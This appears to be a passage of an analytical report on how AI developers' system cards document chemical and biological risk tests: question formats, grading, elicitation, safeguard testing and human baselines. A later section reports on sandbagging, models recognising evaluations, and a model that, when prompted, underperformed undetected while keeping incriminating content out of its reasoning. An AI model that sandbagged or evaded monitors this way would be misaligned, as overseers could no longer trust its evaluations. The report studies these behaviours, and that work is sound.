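A company can write a decent framework and then not apply it in its cards. The institute's panel credited xAI's framework with some useful threat modelling and thresholds. But according to the institute's evidence sheet, xAI did not place Grok 4.1 in any risk tier in the model's card. SaferAI's ratings are therefore useful for judging a company's rules, but they can't show whether a reader of its latest card could follow the company's argument for releasing the model.

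### Why the verdicts differ

The fall from 58 to 40 in the Transparency Index does not mean that system cards got worse. Only 5 of the 100 indicators concern risks, and each is a yes-or-no question. Once a company publishes its risk tests at release, describing them better does not raise its score on that indicator.

Some of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Wan and colleagues scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time in 2025, and these four averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, which would remove roughly half of the fall from 58. The comparison is still inexact because some companies scored in 2024 were not scored in 2025.

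Participation also fell. In 2024 all 14 scored companies sent in transparency reports, and many used them to publish information for the first time. In 2025 only seven did, so the team had to assemble the evidence for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to it.

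But some of the decline was probably real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its earlier level, even though Meta submitted a report both times. It's hard to say how much of that drop reflects stricter indicators, but Google and Amazon were scored on the same ones and lost only six and two points.

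The evidence that cards have become more detailed is less formal. Reed and colleagues describe it as their overall impression, and they did not grade any earlier cards. Their impression fits the growth in page counts and the institute's evidence on tests related to AI research. In the institute's earlier comparison, three companies' documents included such tests, and by June 2026 Meta's did too.

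However, a company can drop uplift trials, one of its most informative kinds of test, even as its cards get longer. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and the institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 card.

The measures agree better when they cover the same thing. The STREAM audit and the Transparency Index cover the same generation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so their results can be compared. The institute graded later models from the same companies.

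| Company | Reed and colleagues: criteria at least partly met by a well-documented ChemBio test | Wan and colleagues: indicators on risks | Wan and colleagues: all 100 indicators | Future of Life Institute: Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 of 20 (o3) | 3 of 5 | 35 | C+ (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 11 of 23 (Claude Opus 4) | 3 of 5 | 46 or 43 | C+ (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Google | 5 of 19 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 of 5 | 41 | C+ (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

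Google scores lower than the other two companies on the risk indicators, as it does in the STREAM audit. Its total is higher than OpenAI's mainly because it discloses more about other matters, such as the sources of its training data. The institute gave all three companies the same letter grade, but it too noted that Google's model cards were slightly less detailed.

These assessments aren't fully independent of one another. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, also co-authored STREAM. Robert Trager, a member of the institute's panel, holds a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Reed and Righetti work. People who know each other's work may well share assumptions about what a good report contains.

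Stein-Perlman's ranking, which puts Google first, looks like the exception. One likely reason is that he read everything a company had published, including Google DeepMind's separate research paper on its tests. Reed and colleagues graded only the model card. Google's rank therefore depends on whether the grader also reads the other documents its model card cites.

Like STREAM, the Transparency Index gives credit for disclosure, not for the quality of the testing. Wan and colleagues gave one point for naming the outsiders hired to test for risks, even if those outsiders had only a few days. The institute's panel could consider such details because its members made overall judgments, but readers can't see how they did so. A reader who wants to know whether a particular card justifies a release would need both a checklist, which is easier to verify, and an expert panel, which can notice a bad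 test.

Grades also go out of date quickly, because a company may publish several cards between rounds of grading. Reed and colleagues graded cards from spring 2025, and Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 or Muse Spark 1.3. The institute graded Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the others. It stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic published the Fable 5 card.

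## Do readers learn what was in the tests?

Developers usually name their tests but often tell readers little about the questions or how the answers were marked. These details can change what a score means. In OpenAI's card for o3, the model looked no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. A difference appeared only when another organisation gave both models a harder form of the same test.

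### How an easier format hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists several answers. The model picks one answer in the single-answer form, but in the multiple-response form, which SecureBio recommends, it must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

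OpenAI used the single-answer form, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models in the multiple-response form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues compared the two results and suggest that extra ability may no longer have raised scores on the easier form. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some biology benchmarks level off well below 100%, probably because of errors in the questions or answer keys, which could explain a ceiling of 59%.

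The harder form also magnifies small differences in ability, because a model must judge every statement correctly rather than just find one option more plausible than the others. If a question has five statements and the judgments are independent, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly would get 35% of questions fully right, and one that judges 85% correctly would get 44%. Under these simplified assumptions, a gain of four percentage points in accuracy per statement is enough to produce the whole gap between o1 and o3.

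The format may not fully explain why the o3 card showed no progress over o1. OpenAI used an early version of the VCT with slightly different questions, and chance could have hidden a small gap. Still, o3 got about a quarter more questions right than o1 in the recommended form. OpenAI did say that it had used the single-answer form, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so the choice of format was reasonable at the time. But the card did not warn readers that equal scores on an easy format are weak evidence of equal ability.

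### Changes that readers can follow

OpenAI explained much better how it had converted ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Each question gives a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, along with the failed result, and the model must say how to fix the procedure. Reed and colleagues singled out OpenAI's explanation of the change as very clear, though McCaslin and colleagues had been less favourable. The explanation was only a sentence or two long, and a similar note on the VCT could have been just as short.

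Without such notes, two tests with the same name can look interchangeable. OpenAI and Anthropic both report a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", which each worked on with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. AAV is a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and the model must predict which altered versions of its shell will assemble properly. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and web search, then measures how well it ranks 1,100 others. Anthropic gives it 1,000 unpublished sequences without labels or internet access, and asks how likely each one is to work. They also score the results on different scales, so GPT-6 Astra's 0.528 can't be compared with any figure in the Claude Fable 5 card. Readers can see these differences only because both companies described their set-ups in detail.

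Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. This suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what a tester ran, although the study didn't look specifically at dangerous capability tests, and weapons tests may differ.

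### What an example question would show

Readers can look up the original version of a published benchmark, but for a private one they have only the card. The Claude Opus 4 card included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic described the set as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in the weaponization pathway. They point out that readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or a detailed technical one.

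Anthropic's description would fit very different questions, such as one about which countries once ran weapons programmes and one that asked the model to find the fault in a production process. A high score might be worrying on the second kind but not on the first. One sample question would show which kind Anthropic had used.

Developers can publish example questions without revealing anything dangerous. In a 2024 report on an early warning system for AI-aided biological threats, OpenAI printed examples with the most sensitive parts removed, such as references to a specific pathogen. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but the reader still learns that the question asks for a step-by-step procedure, that a good answer runs to about a thousand words, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. An example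 like this would settle most of the doubts about the Opus 4 questions. Models might train on published questions, but that is a weaker objection to releasing a single example than to releasing the whole test.

An example can also mislead if the developer picks an unusually easy one, so STREAM gives full credit only if the developer says whether the example is typical.

A careful description can do some of what an example question does. OpenAI explains that for TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used themselves. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, adding a mistake such as poor homogenization technique and describing the failed result. Readers can picture such a question quite well, but they would need an example to judge how hard the mistakes are to spot.

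### Who marks the answers

A simple script can mark a multiple-choice test, but marking written answers takes judgment. Developers often use another AI model for this, because expert graders are slow and expensive. OpenAI did so for o3. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the grading model, describe its instructions, and say whether they compared its marks with those of human experts or another automated grader.

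The choice of grader matters because researchers have found that models can recognise answers from their own family and score them higher. The grader's instructions matter because a rubric can be too lenient or too strict, for example by rejecting a correct answer given in different units. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, the grader compares each step of a response with a reference answer and awards a point if the content and level of detail match. It marks each response five times, and the developer takes the median.

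In their example of a check against humans, three microbiologists mark a random tenth of the responses, and the correlation between their marks and the model's is about 0.8. This is useful evidence, but a grader that gave every answer one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. When a developer compares the score with a threshold, readers also need to know how often the grader accepts answers that experts reject, and how often it rejects answers that they accept.

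The ProtocolQA result in the Astra card shows how much this could matter. OpenAI reports a score of 45.4%, counting refusals as correct, against a threshold of 54% based on expert performance. A grader that wrongly rejected about one in six correct answers would account for the shortfall. If the same grader also graded the experts' answers, the threshold would be too low as well, and the errors would partly cancel out. OpenAI doesn't say who or what graded either set of answers. The uncertainty didn't affect the safeguards, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on the three other tests of the same kind and OpenAI treated it as High capability anyway.

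The developer also has to decide how to mark refusals. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down), Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%. Counting refusals and partial refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. Leaving those questions out, as SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, would give 86%. The threshold is 80%, so Astra falls below it under the first marking rule and above it under the other two. OpenAI publishes the 63% and 90% scores and explains the difference, which lets readers work out the 86%.

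Some graders are specialised scientific models. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model being tested designed DNA sequences and another model, BPNet, predicted how strongly proteins would bind to them. OpenAI explains that the test measured success against BPNet's predictions and did not establish whether the sequences would work in a laboratory. A more capable model might learn to reproduce BPNet's mistakes. Readers could not have discovered this limitation from the scores.

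The Fable 5 card reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview and below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric, and doesn't think the model has become less capable. That explanation is plausible, but readers can't check it without seeing the rubric or an answer. Anthropic also doesn't say whether people or a model applied the rubric.

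### Has reporting improved since spring 2025?

The STREAM audit predates the 2026 cards, so the table below, which covers benchmarks and other automated tests, draws directly on the ChemBio sections of cards from the same three companies: section 10.1.1 of the Astra card, pages 19–35 of the Fable 5 card, and the results row on page 8 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| What readers learn | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
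|---|---|---|---|
| Threat behind the tests | Stated for each group of tests | Stated for each group of tests | One statement for the whole domain |
| Type of question or task | Stated for every test | Stated, with details of three tests left to earlier cards | No test named |
| Example question | None | None | None |
| Who marked written or long answers | Not stated | Not stated for the virology tasks; Dyno marked the RNA design task | No test named |
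| Changes to tests | Stated for ProtocolQA; two tests retired, with reasons | New measures and corrected older scores, with reasons | No test named |

The clearest failure is the lack of example questions. No card in the audit included one, and none of these three does, even though OpenAI showed in 2024 that it could publish redacted examples.

Reporting on threats is much better. OpenAI ties its four troubleshooting tests to novices who want to make known weapons, because it considers lack of laboratory skill one of their main obstacles. It also says when a test represents the threat poorly. In one new test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and OpenAI notes that the underlying experiment introduced no new mutations and used viruses that couldn't reproduce. Anthropic similarly calls its two Dyno tests necessary but insufficient indicators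 of the ability to design novel biological sequences.

OpenAI has also fixed the problem with the VCT. The Astra card says the model had to identify the complete set of true statements, following SecureBio's preferred settings. Anthropic was already using this multiple-response form for Claude Opus 4, according to Reed and colleagues, but the Fable 5 card calls the VCT only a "multiple-choice evaluation", which a reader could easily take to mean the easier form. The expert score of 22.1% is a clue that Anthropic used the harder form, because the score comes from that form. Anthropic says it described its virology tests in detail in earlier cards, but STREAM gives no credit for that because it counts only what the card itself contains.

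Anthropic is more open about its other changes. It introduced new measures for the RNA design task because they separated recent models better, but kept the old ones for its benchmarks of notable capability so that readers could compare results with earlier cards. It also revised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 after finding errors in how the model had called its tools. It gives more detail about grading for exercises with human participants than for its automated tests. It reports, for instance, that external experts graded the plans from its biological uplift trial, while red-teamers judged the feasibility of scenarios they had helped the model produce.

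Google's cards have become less informative. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card charted results on six ChemBio benchmarks, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports only that the model can provide accurate and actionable information but falls short on critical stages. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that "we don't get details" about these safety tests.

For more detail, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model. That report names the VCT and another benchmark, LAB-Bench, and explains that testers shuffled the answer options and repeated the questions. It also describes open-ended questions on a range of threat scenarios, but gives no examples and doesn't identify who assessed the answers. All its scores are for earlier models. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google gave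 Gemini 3.1 Pro the VCT or, if so, which form.

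## Do reports say how the model's abilities were drawn out?

The larger developers now usually name a few of the steps they took to draw out a model's abilities, such as switching on a longer reasoning mode or giving the model tools. But judging by the notes that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its 2026 index, none of the nine companies it graded reported everything a reader would need, and four reported nothing. This matters because a low score may mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, even when the developer describes the test's questions and marking well.

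### What a full account would contain

Reed and colleagues list prompting, scaffolding, sampling strategies and the computing power spent on each answer among the choices that can change a benchmark score. STREAM has three criteria on the subject, which cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques. In practice a reader needs to know

- which version of the model the testers used, because an early snapshot from training may lack skills that the released model has;
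- which safeguards they left on, because a refusal often counts as a wrong answer;
- what prompts they wrote, because a model may answer briefly unless someone asks for every step;
- what scaffold and tools the model had, because without a search engine or a working code tool it may fail tasks it could otherwise finish;
- how much reasoning effort and how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) they allowed, because a model that runs out of tokens stops halfway;
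- how many attempts the model had, and whether the score is the average or the best of them;
- whether they gave the model extra training for the task, which can remove refusals or bring out a skill that prompting doesn't.

Some of these effects are very large. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark from 5% to 71%. Other effects are easy to miss. For example, Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's lower score on a long virology task to shorter answers that skipped small steps. If that is right, a prompt asking for every step might have recovered some of the points.

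The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Its average score is 20%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, which testers call "pass@4", is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With ten attempts ("pass@10"), it is 89%. A card that gave only the 20% would greatly understate what the model can do for someone who can try ten times.

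Whether the 20% average or the 89% pass@10 rate better reflects risk depends on whether an attacker can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A hacker quickly finds out whether an exploit works, so pass@10 seems fair. Someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks and scarce materials to test each one, so the average is probably closer to what that person would get from the model.

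Giving a model more computing time to reason doesn't always raise its score. According to the institute, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests in Deep Think, a mode that provides this extra time, than it did without it. A card with only the Deep Think result would have understated the model's ability. Cards that met STREAM's criterion for reporting results under alternative test conditions would reveal cases like this.

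A full account can be short. For the invented virology test in the first section, it could read: "We tested the final version of the model and a helpful-only version, with all filters off. Both had web search, a code tool and a prompt that asked for step-by-step answers. We used the highest reasoning setting, with up to 200,000 tokens per question. We ran each question ten times, report the average, and did no extra training." These four sentences cover all seven items except the exact wording of the prompt.

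Rough elicitation may be good enough for a test if the model scores far below the level that would worry the developer. But readers can judge whether the margin is wide enough only if they know how rough the elicitation was.

### What the spring 2025 cards gave

None of the three cards in the STREAM audit earned even partial credit for describing its elicitation techniques in detail, though Reed and colleagues found that many cards give some basic information. OpenAI warned in the o3 card that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities".

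That warning is correct, but it applies to every test of every model, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether a score is slightly or far below the model's true ability. Reed and colleagues want enough detail for readers to judge whether a more tailored approach would have given a different result. They suspect that developers hold back some of this detail because it could help attackers or has commercial value.

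### What nine companies reported in 2026

The institute's panel gave each company one grade for the whole Risk Assessment domain, so no company has a separate grade for how clearly it explains its elicitation. The staff's notes on each company's flagship model are more useful here.

Anthropic reported that it used extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before answering, in most ChemBio tests of Claude Opus 4.7. For the long virology tasks, it gave the model a scaffold with specialised biology tools and search. It also tested helpful-only versions on ChemBio and AI research. The institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of AI research and scheming.

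In a test on protein binding, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer and a browser and scored it by pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. Outside researchers received versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less often, with the content filters off. The institute found open-ended probing only in those researchers' accounts.

The only detail Google gave about elicitation in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card was that it had used Deep Think mode. The institute took its other notes on Google's elicitation from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which describes multi-turn questions for weapons tests and scaffolds for cyber and AI research tests. Those details may not hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outside testers, whose work covered weapons, received Gemini 3.1 Pro with its safety filters off. Google changed the model after the final round of safety tests and described the changes, so readers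 know that the tested and released versions differ.

Meta disclosed more specifics about Muse Spark than its overall ranking might suggest. It sampled up to ten responses per task in one ChemBio test, gave agents (versions of the model that act in steps) tools for computational biology, and also used a helpful-only version. Meta ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and the institute notes that this makes the results a lower-bound estimate. Isolating the model was sensible, because a model with internet access could leak the test material, but the most worrying tests may therefore have the weakest elicitation.

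xAI reported only that it had removed the safeguards from Grok 4.1 for its tests of dual-use abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The institute found no information on elicitation from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

The table shows what the institute recorded about ChemBio tests for the five companies that reported something. A dash means the institute recorded nothing, which could reflect a gap in the company's documents or in the institute's notes. Four of the five models now have successors, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.6.

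| Item | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the Gemini 3 Pro report | Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the released version the one in the final tests? | Yes | Yes | No, but Google described the changes | Yes | – |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only versions | Reduced-refusal versions for outside testers | Safety filters off for outside testers | Helpful-only version | Versions without safeguards |
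| Prompts | – | – | Multi-turn questions | – | – |
| Scaffold and tools | Biology and search tools for long virology tasks | Computer and browser for a protein test | – | Biology tools for agents, none for sensitive tests | – |
| Reasoning effort | Extended thinking in most tests | – | Deep Think mode | – | – |
| Token budget | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attempts | – | pass@4 in a protein test | – | Up to ten responses per task in one test | – |
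| Extra training for the task | – | – | – | – | – |

The bottom row is the most worrying. The institute's notes mention no company that trained a model specifically for the dangerous task, although Barnett and Thiergart counted such training among developers' advantages over attackers. The institute's definition of elicitation includes fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples), so its staff would probably have recorded it. Either the companies didn't do it or they didn't report it, and both possibilities weaken a rule-out.

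Omitting the token budget matters most for long tasks. The virology tasks can require many steps, so without the budget a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because it ran out of tokens.

The newest cards fill a few of these gaps. Anthropic says that the results in the Fable 5 card come from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, and that it notes throughout whether it tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5. In the Astra card, OpenAI lists the tools and the number of worked examples used in its test on virus shells.

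### Testing with and without safeguards

A test of a helpful-only model shows what the model can do, but most users will use the version with safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report tests of both. They published the article through FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

Testing before mitigations shows how much harm an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, whether through a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering), fine-tuning, or theft of the model's files. Testing after mitigations shows whether the safeguards work and how easily an ordinary user could still reach the dangerous abilities. Readers need both results to judge the risk. A model may also seem safe only because it knows little, and then the results don't show whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

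Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
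|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | below 15% |

Only GPT-4o exceeds both thresholds, which are 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. The knowledge test alone would group o1 with GPT-4o, although o1 refused far more often, and the compliance test alone would group o1 with Claude and Gemini, although its safety depends much more on its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers, provided that nobody could steal the model's files or fine-tune it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with broader access.

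By a rough calculation, GPT-4o would have answered 35–38% of the dangerous requests correctly, and o1 fewer than about 11%, if each model were as accurate on them as on the harmless questions. That assumption is generous, because choosing the right option in a quiz is easier than giving someone usable instructions.

Bowen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say that the demonstration was not a formal safety evaluation. A model can also agree to a request and get the chemistry wrong, so compliance rates don't measure how useful the help was. A low compliance rate is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who is good at jailbreaks, which is why they also recommend testing safeguards against deliberate attacks. But the central point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Two models with the same knowledge differed by more than a factor of three in how often they shared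 it, and a card with only one kind of test would not have shown this difference.

In a comparison by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI did best because it reported tests of o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered a single sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic tests with safeguards, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for R1. The article is dated July 2025, but the comparison predates the o3 card of April 2025, which it describes as still to come.

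More developers now evaluate their models both with and without protections. Meta says that it evaluated Muse Spark before and after applying them. According to the institute's notes, the unprotected model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for ChemBio, and the protected one fell to "moderate or lower". Readers can therefore see that Meta's case for release rests on the safeguards and not on a lack of ability.

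Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which allows a similar comparison. The Fable 5 card reports that Mythos 5 is Anthropic's strongest model on cyber tasks, while Fable 5 performs much like the older Claude Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's filters pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8. On chemical and biological risks, Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

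"Without safeguards" can mean that testers removed the filters, the trained refusals or both, and readers of any card need to know which. Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's extra filters, but the training that teaches a model to refuse is a separate safeguard. Anthropic's card lists a helpful-only model as a distinct test subject in the section on deliberate underperformance.

Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI did for one of Astra's two scores on tacit knowledge, is a partial substitute for testing a helpful-only model. It takes the developer almost no extra work and keeps refusals from hiding any ability. But it overstates the ability of a model that would have answered some of those questions wrongly, and a long task is hard to score if the model refuses halfway through.

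### When developers doubt their own results

Anthropic has sometimes reported that its elicitation fell short. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the Subversion Strategy test, which measures whether a model can time rare harmful actions well enough to avoid notice. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports that Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" on this test, enough to undermine its confidence in the results, and had no alternative test. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testing failed to bring it out.

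Mowshowitz would assume that future models have this ability, and would distrust any model that fails the test, because a model planning sabotage has a reason to fail it. This seems the right default when a developer has no good elicitation method, because the alternative is to be reassured by a result that the developer itself doubts.

A model that fails a test on purpose is sandbagging. Sandbagging is a particular problem for elicitation, because better prompts and more attempts help a model that is trying and may do nothing for one that isn't. Anthropic checked for it in the dangerous capability evaluations of Opus 4.6 in several steps:

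1. It drew a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors, low helpfulness, or signs that the model had considered any of these. It also gave a general score for anything unusual or concerning.
3. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10.
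4. Anthropic also looked by hand at tests on which scores had fallen a lot between earlier and later snapshots.

The grader, Sonnet 4.5, found no explicit sandbagging. If it had missed nothing, zero cases in 1,000 would mean that the true rate was probably below 0.3%. But a person reviewed only the cases it flagged, so they wouldn't have seen any it overlooked. Anthropic acknowledged that an assessment like this could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the tested model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

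Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous skills with related harmless ones. A model that is excellent at ordinary biology but oddly weak at virology troubleshooting would deserve a closer look. Readers of the Fable 5 card can try this comparison, because Anthropic reports general life sciences benchmarks, including one on troubleshooting protocols, about 280 pages after the weapons tests. A gap wouldn't prove sandbagging, since refusals or a harder test could also cause it. But a sandbagging model would have to underperform consistently across many subjects to avoid a gap.

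Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned this less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warned that this might not be an improvement, because other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to comply with misuse and harmful instructions, while other measures changed little.

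Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it detects signs of being watched, in which case real users would get more harmful help than the tests suggest. Or noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would refuse in real use too. Either way, the finding bears more directly on tests of safeguards than on tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test can make its safeguards look stronger by refusing, but its capability score falls only if it also deliberately underperforms.

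The problem has grown since then. Anthropic's Fable 5 card reports that Mythos 5 often shows awareness of being evaluated or graded, sometimes without saying so, and devotes 14 pages to measuring and suppressing this awareness. Anthropic also found the model's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than earlier models', which makes checks that rely on reading it less reliable.

Other developers have looked for the same problems. According to the institute, Google runs automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain, and people read some of the transcripts for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Meta considered whether Muse Spark performed selectively in the most dangerous domains. OpenAI had the evaluation organisation Apollo Research test GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. The institute recorded no such check for Grok 4.1.

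OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to evade its monitors, could underperform on evaluations without detection. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Because OpenAI prompted this behaviour, the finding is not evidence that Astra held back on its ChemBio tests. But a check like the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6 would provide little reassurance about Astra, because such checks depend largely on what a model writes down.

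## Are scores compared with human performance?

Developers often compare a model's ChemBio scores with those of human experts, though some compare them only with other models' scores. Developers also differ in how much they say about the experts. A comparison with experts doesn't show whether the model would help a non-expert. An uplift trial tests this directly, but few cards include one.

### What a human baseline needs

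A developer's report that its model "outperformed experts" on a virology test could mean that the model beat leading virologists who had a full day and good pay, or a few biology graduates who rushed through questions outside their field. Under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer that reports human scores should give enough detail to tell these cases apart. It should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them, and how much time and which tools they had. It should also explain any differences between their test and the model's. For full credit, it must add how it motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

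The card must include these details even if another organisation tested the people. A developer that only copies a published expert score into a chart gets credit for the score but not for describing the experts.

In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 people with PhDs who average 62%. They have eight hours, access to the internet but not to AI tools, and pay of $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. The microbiologists among them average 71% on questions about modifying pathogens but only 58% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both kinds of question would do worse than the microbiologists on modification but better on delivery. If the card gave only the group's 62% average, the model would seem better than the experts.

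A flawed human baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If the people tested have too little time or incentive to do well, they score badly and the model looks more dangerous. If each expert answers only the questions in their own specialty while the model answers all of them, the comparison favours the experts and the model looks safer.

The developer also has to choose which human score to use. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 12 people with PhDs, according to the Future of Life Institute. If each person took the whole test, the 36.4% baseline falls between the third- and fourth-best scores and depends mainly on those two people's results.

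The institute also notes that OpenAI used "expert consensus" baselines, a term that needs a definition. Suppose a group of five gets credit for a question when at least three members, working independently, answer it correctly. The group scores 68% if each member is right 60% of the time, but only 32% if each is right 40% of the time. A consensus defined this way would be a tougher standard than the average expert on an easy test and a weaker one on a hard test.

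McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to omit a human baseline, such as legal limits on who may see weapons-related questions, or earlier models already scoring far above experts. In these cases, they ask the developer to explain the omission and provide another point of comparison. A developer whose model is behind the frontier can show that it scores lower than a more capable model. Alternatively, a panel of specialists can decide which scores would worry them. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher highly concerning.

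Comparing a model only with other models carries a risk called "ratcheting". Each new model may look only a little better than the last, even after the series has reached a worrying level.

### What expert scores revealed about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six ChemBio tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but not whether any score was high enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from three studies published before the card. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

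They note that a score below expert level is a natural basis for ruling out a dangerous capability. Google could not have made that argument on at least three of the six tests. The new chart therefore removes one of the simplest arguments that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but it doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, because beating experts on a written test doesn't show that a model can do their work.

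Reed and colleagues caution that the experts took the harder multiple-response form of the virology test, while the model took the single-answer form. The comparison therefore favors the model. OpenAI's o1 scored 24 points higher on the easier form, which gives a rough idea of how much. If the experts, who averaged about 22% on the harder form, had gained as many points, they would have scored about 46% on the easier one. This is only an illustration, because people and models may not gain equally from an easier format.

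The conclusion doesn't depend on that test. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be ahead of the experts on two or three of the remaining five. The expert scores come from three separate studies, with different people taking different tests, so the chart doesn't show how the model compares with any one group.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores on the virology test in the o3 and Claude Opus 4 cards. Google left out the expert scores. It had a reasonable excuse, because it had used an early version of the test, but so had OpenAI. Including the scores with a note about the difference would have been more helpful.

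### Human comparisons on newer cards

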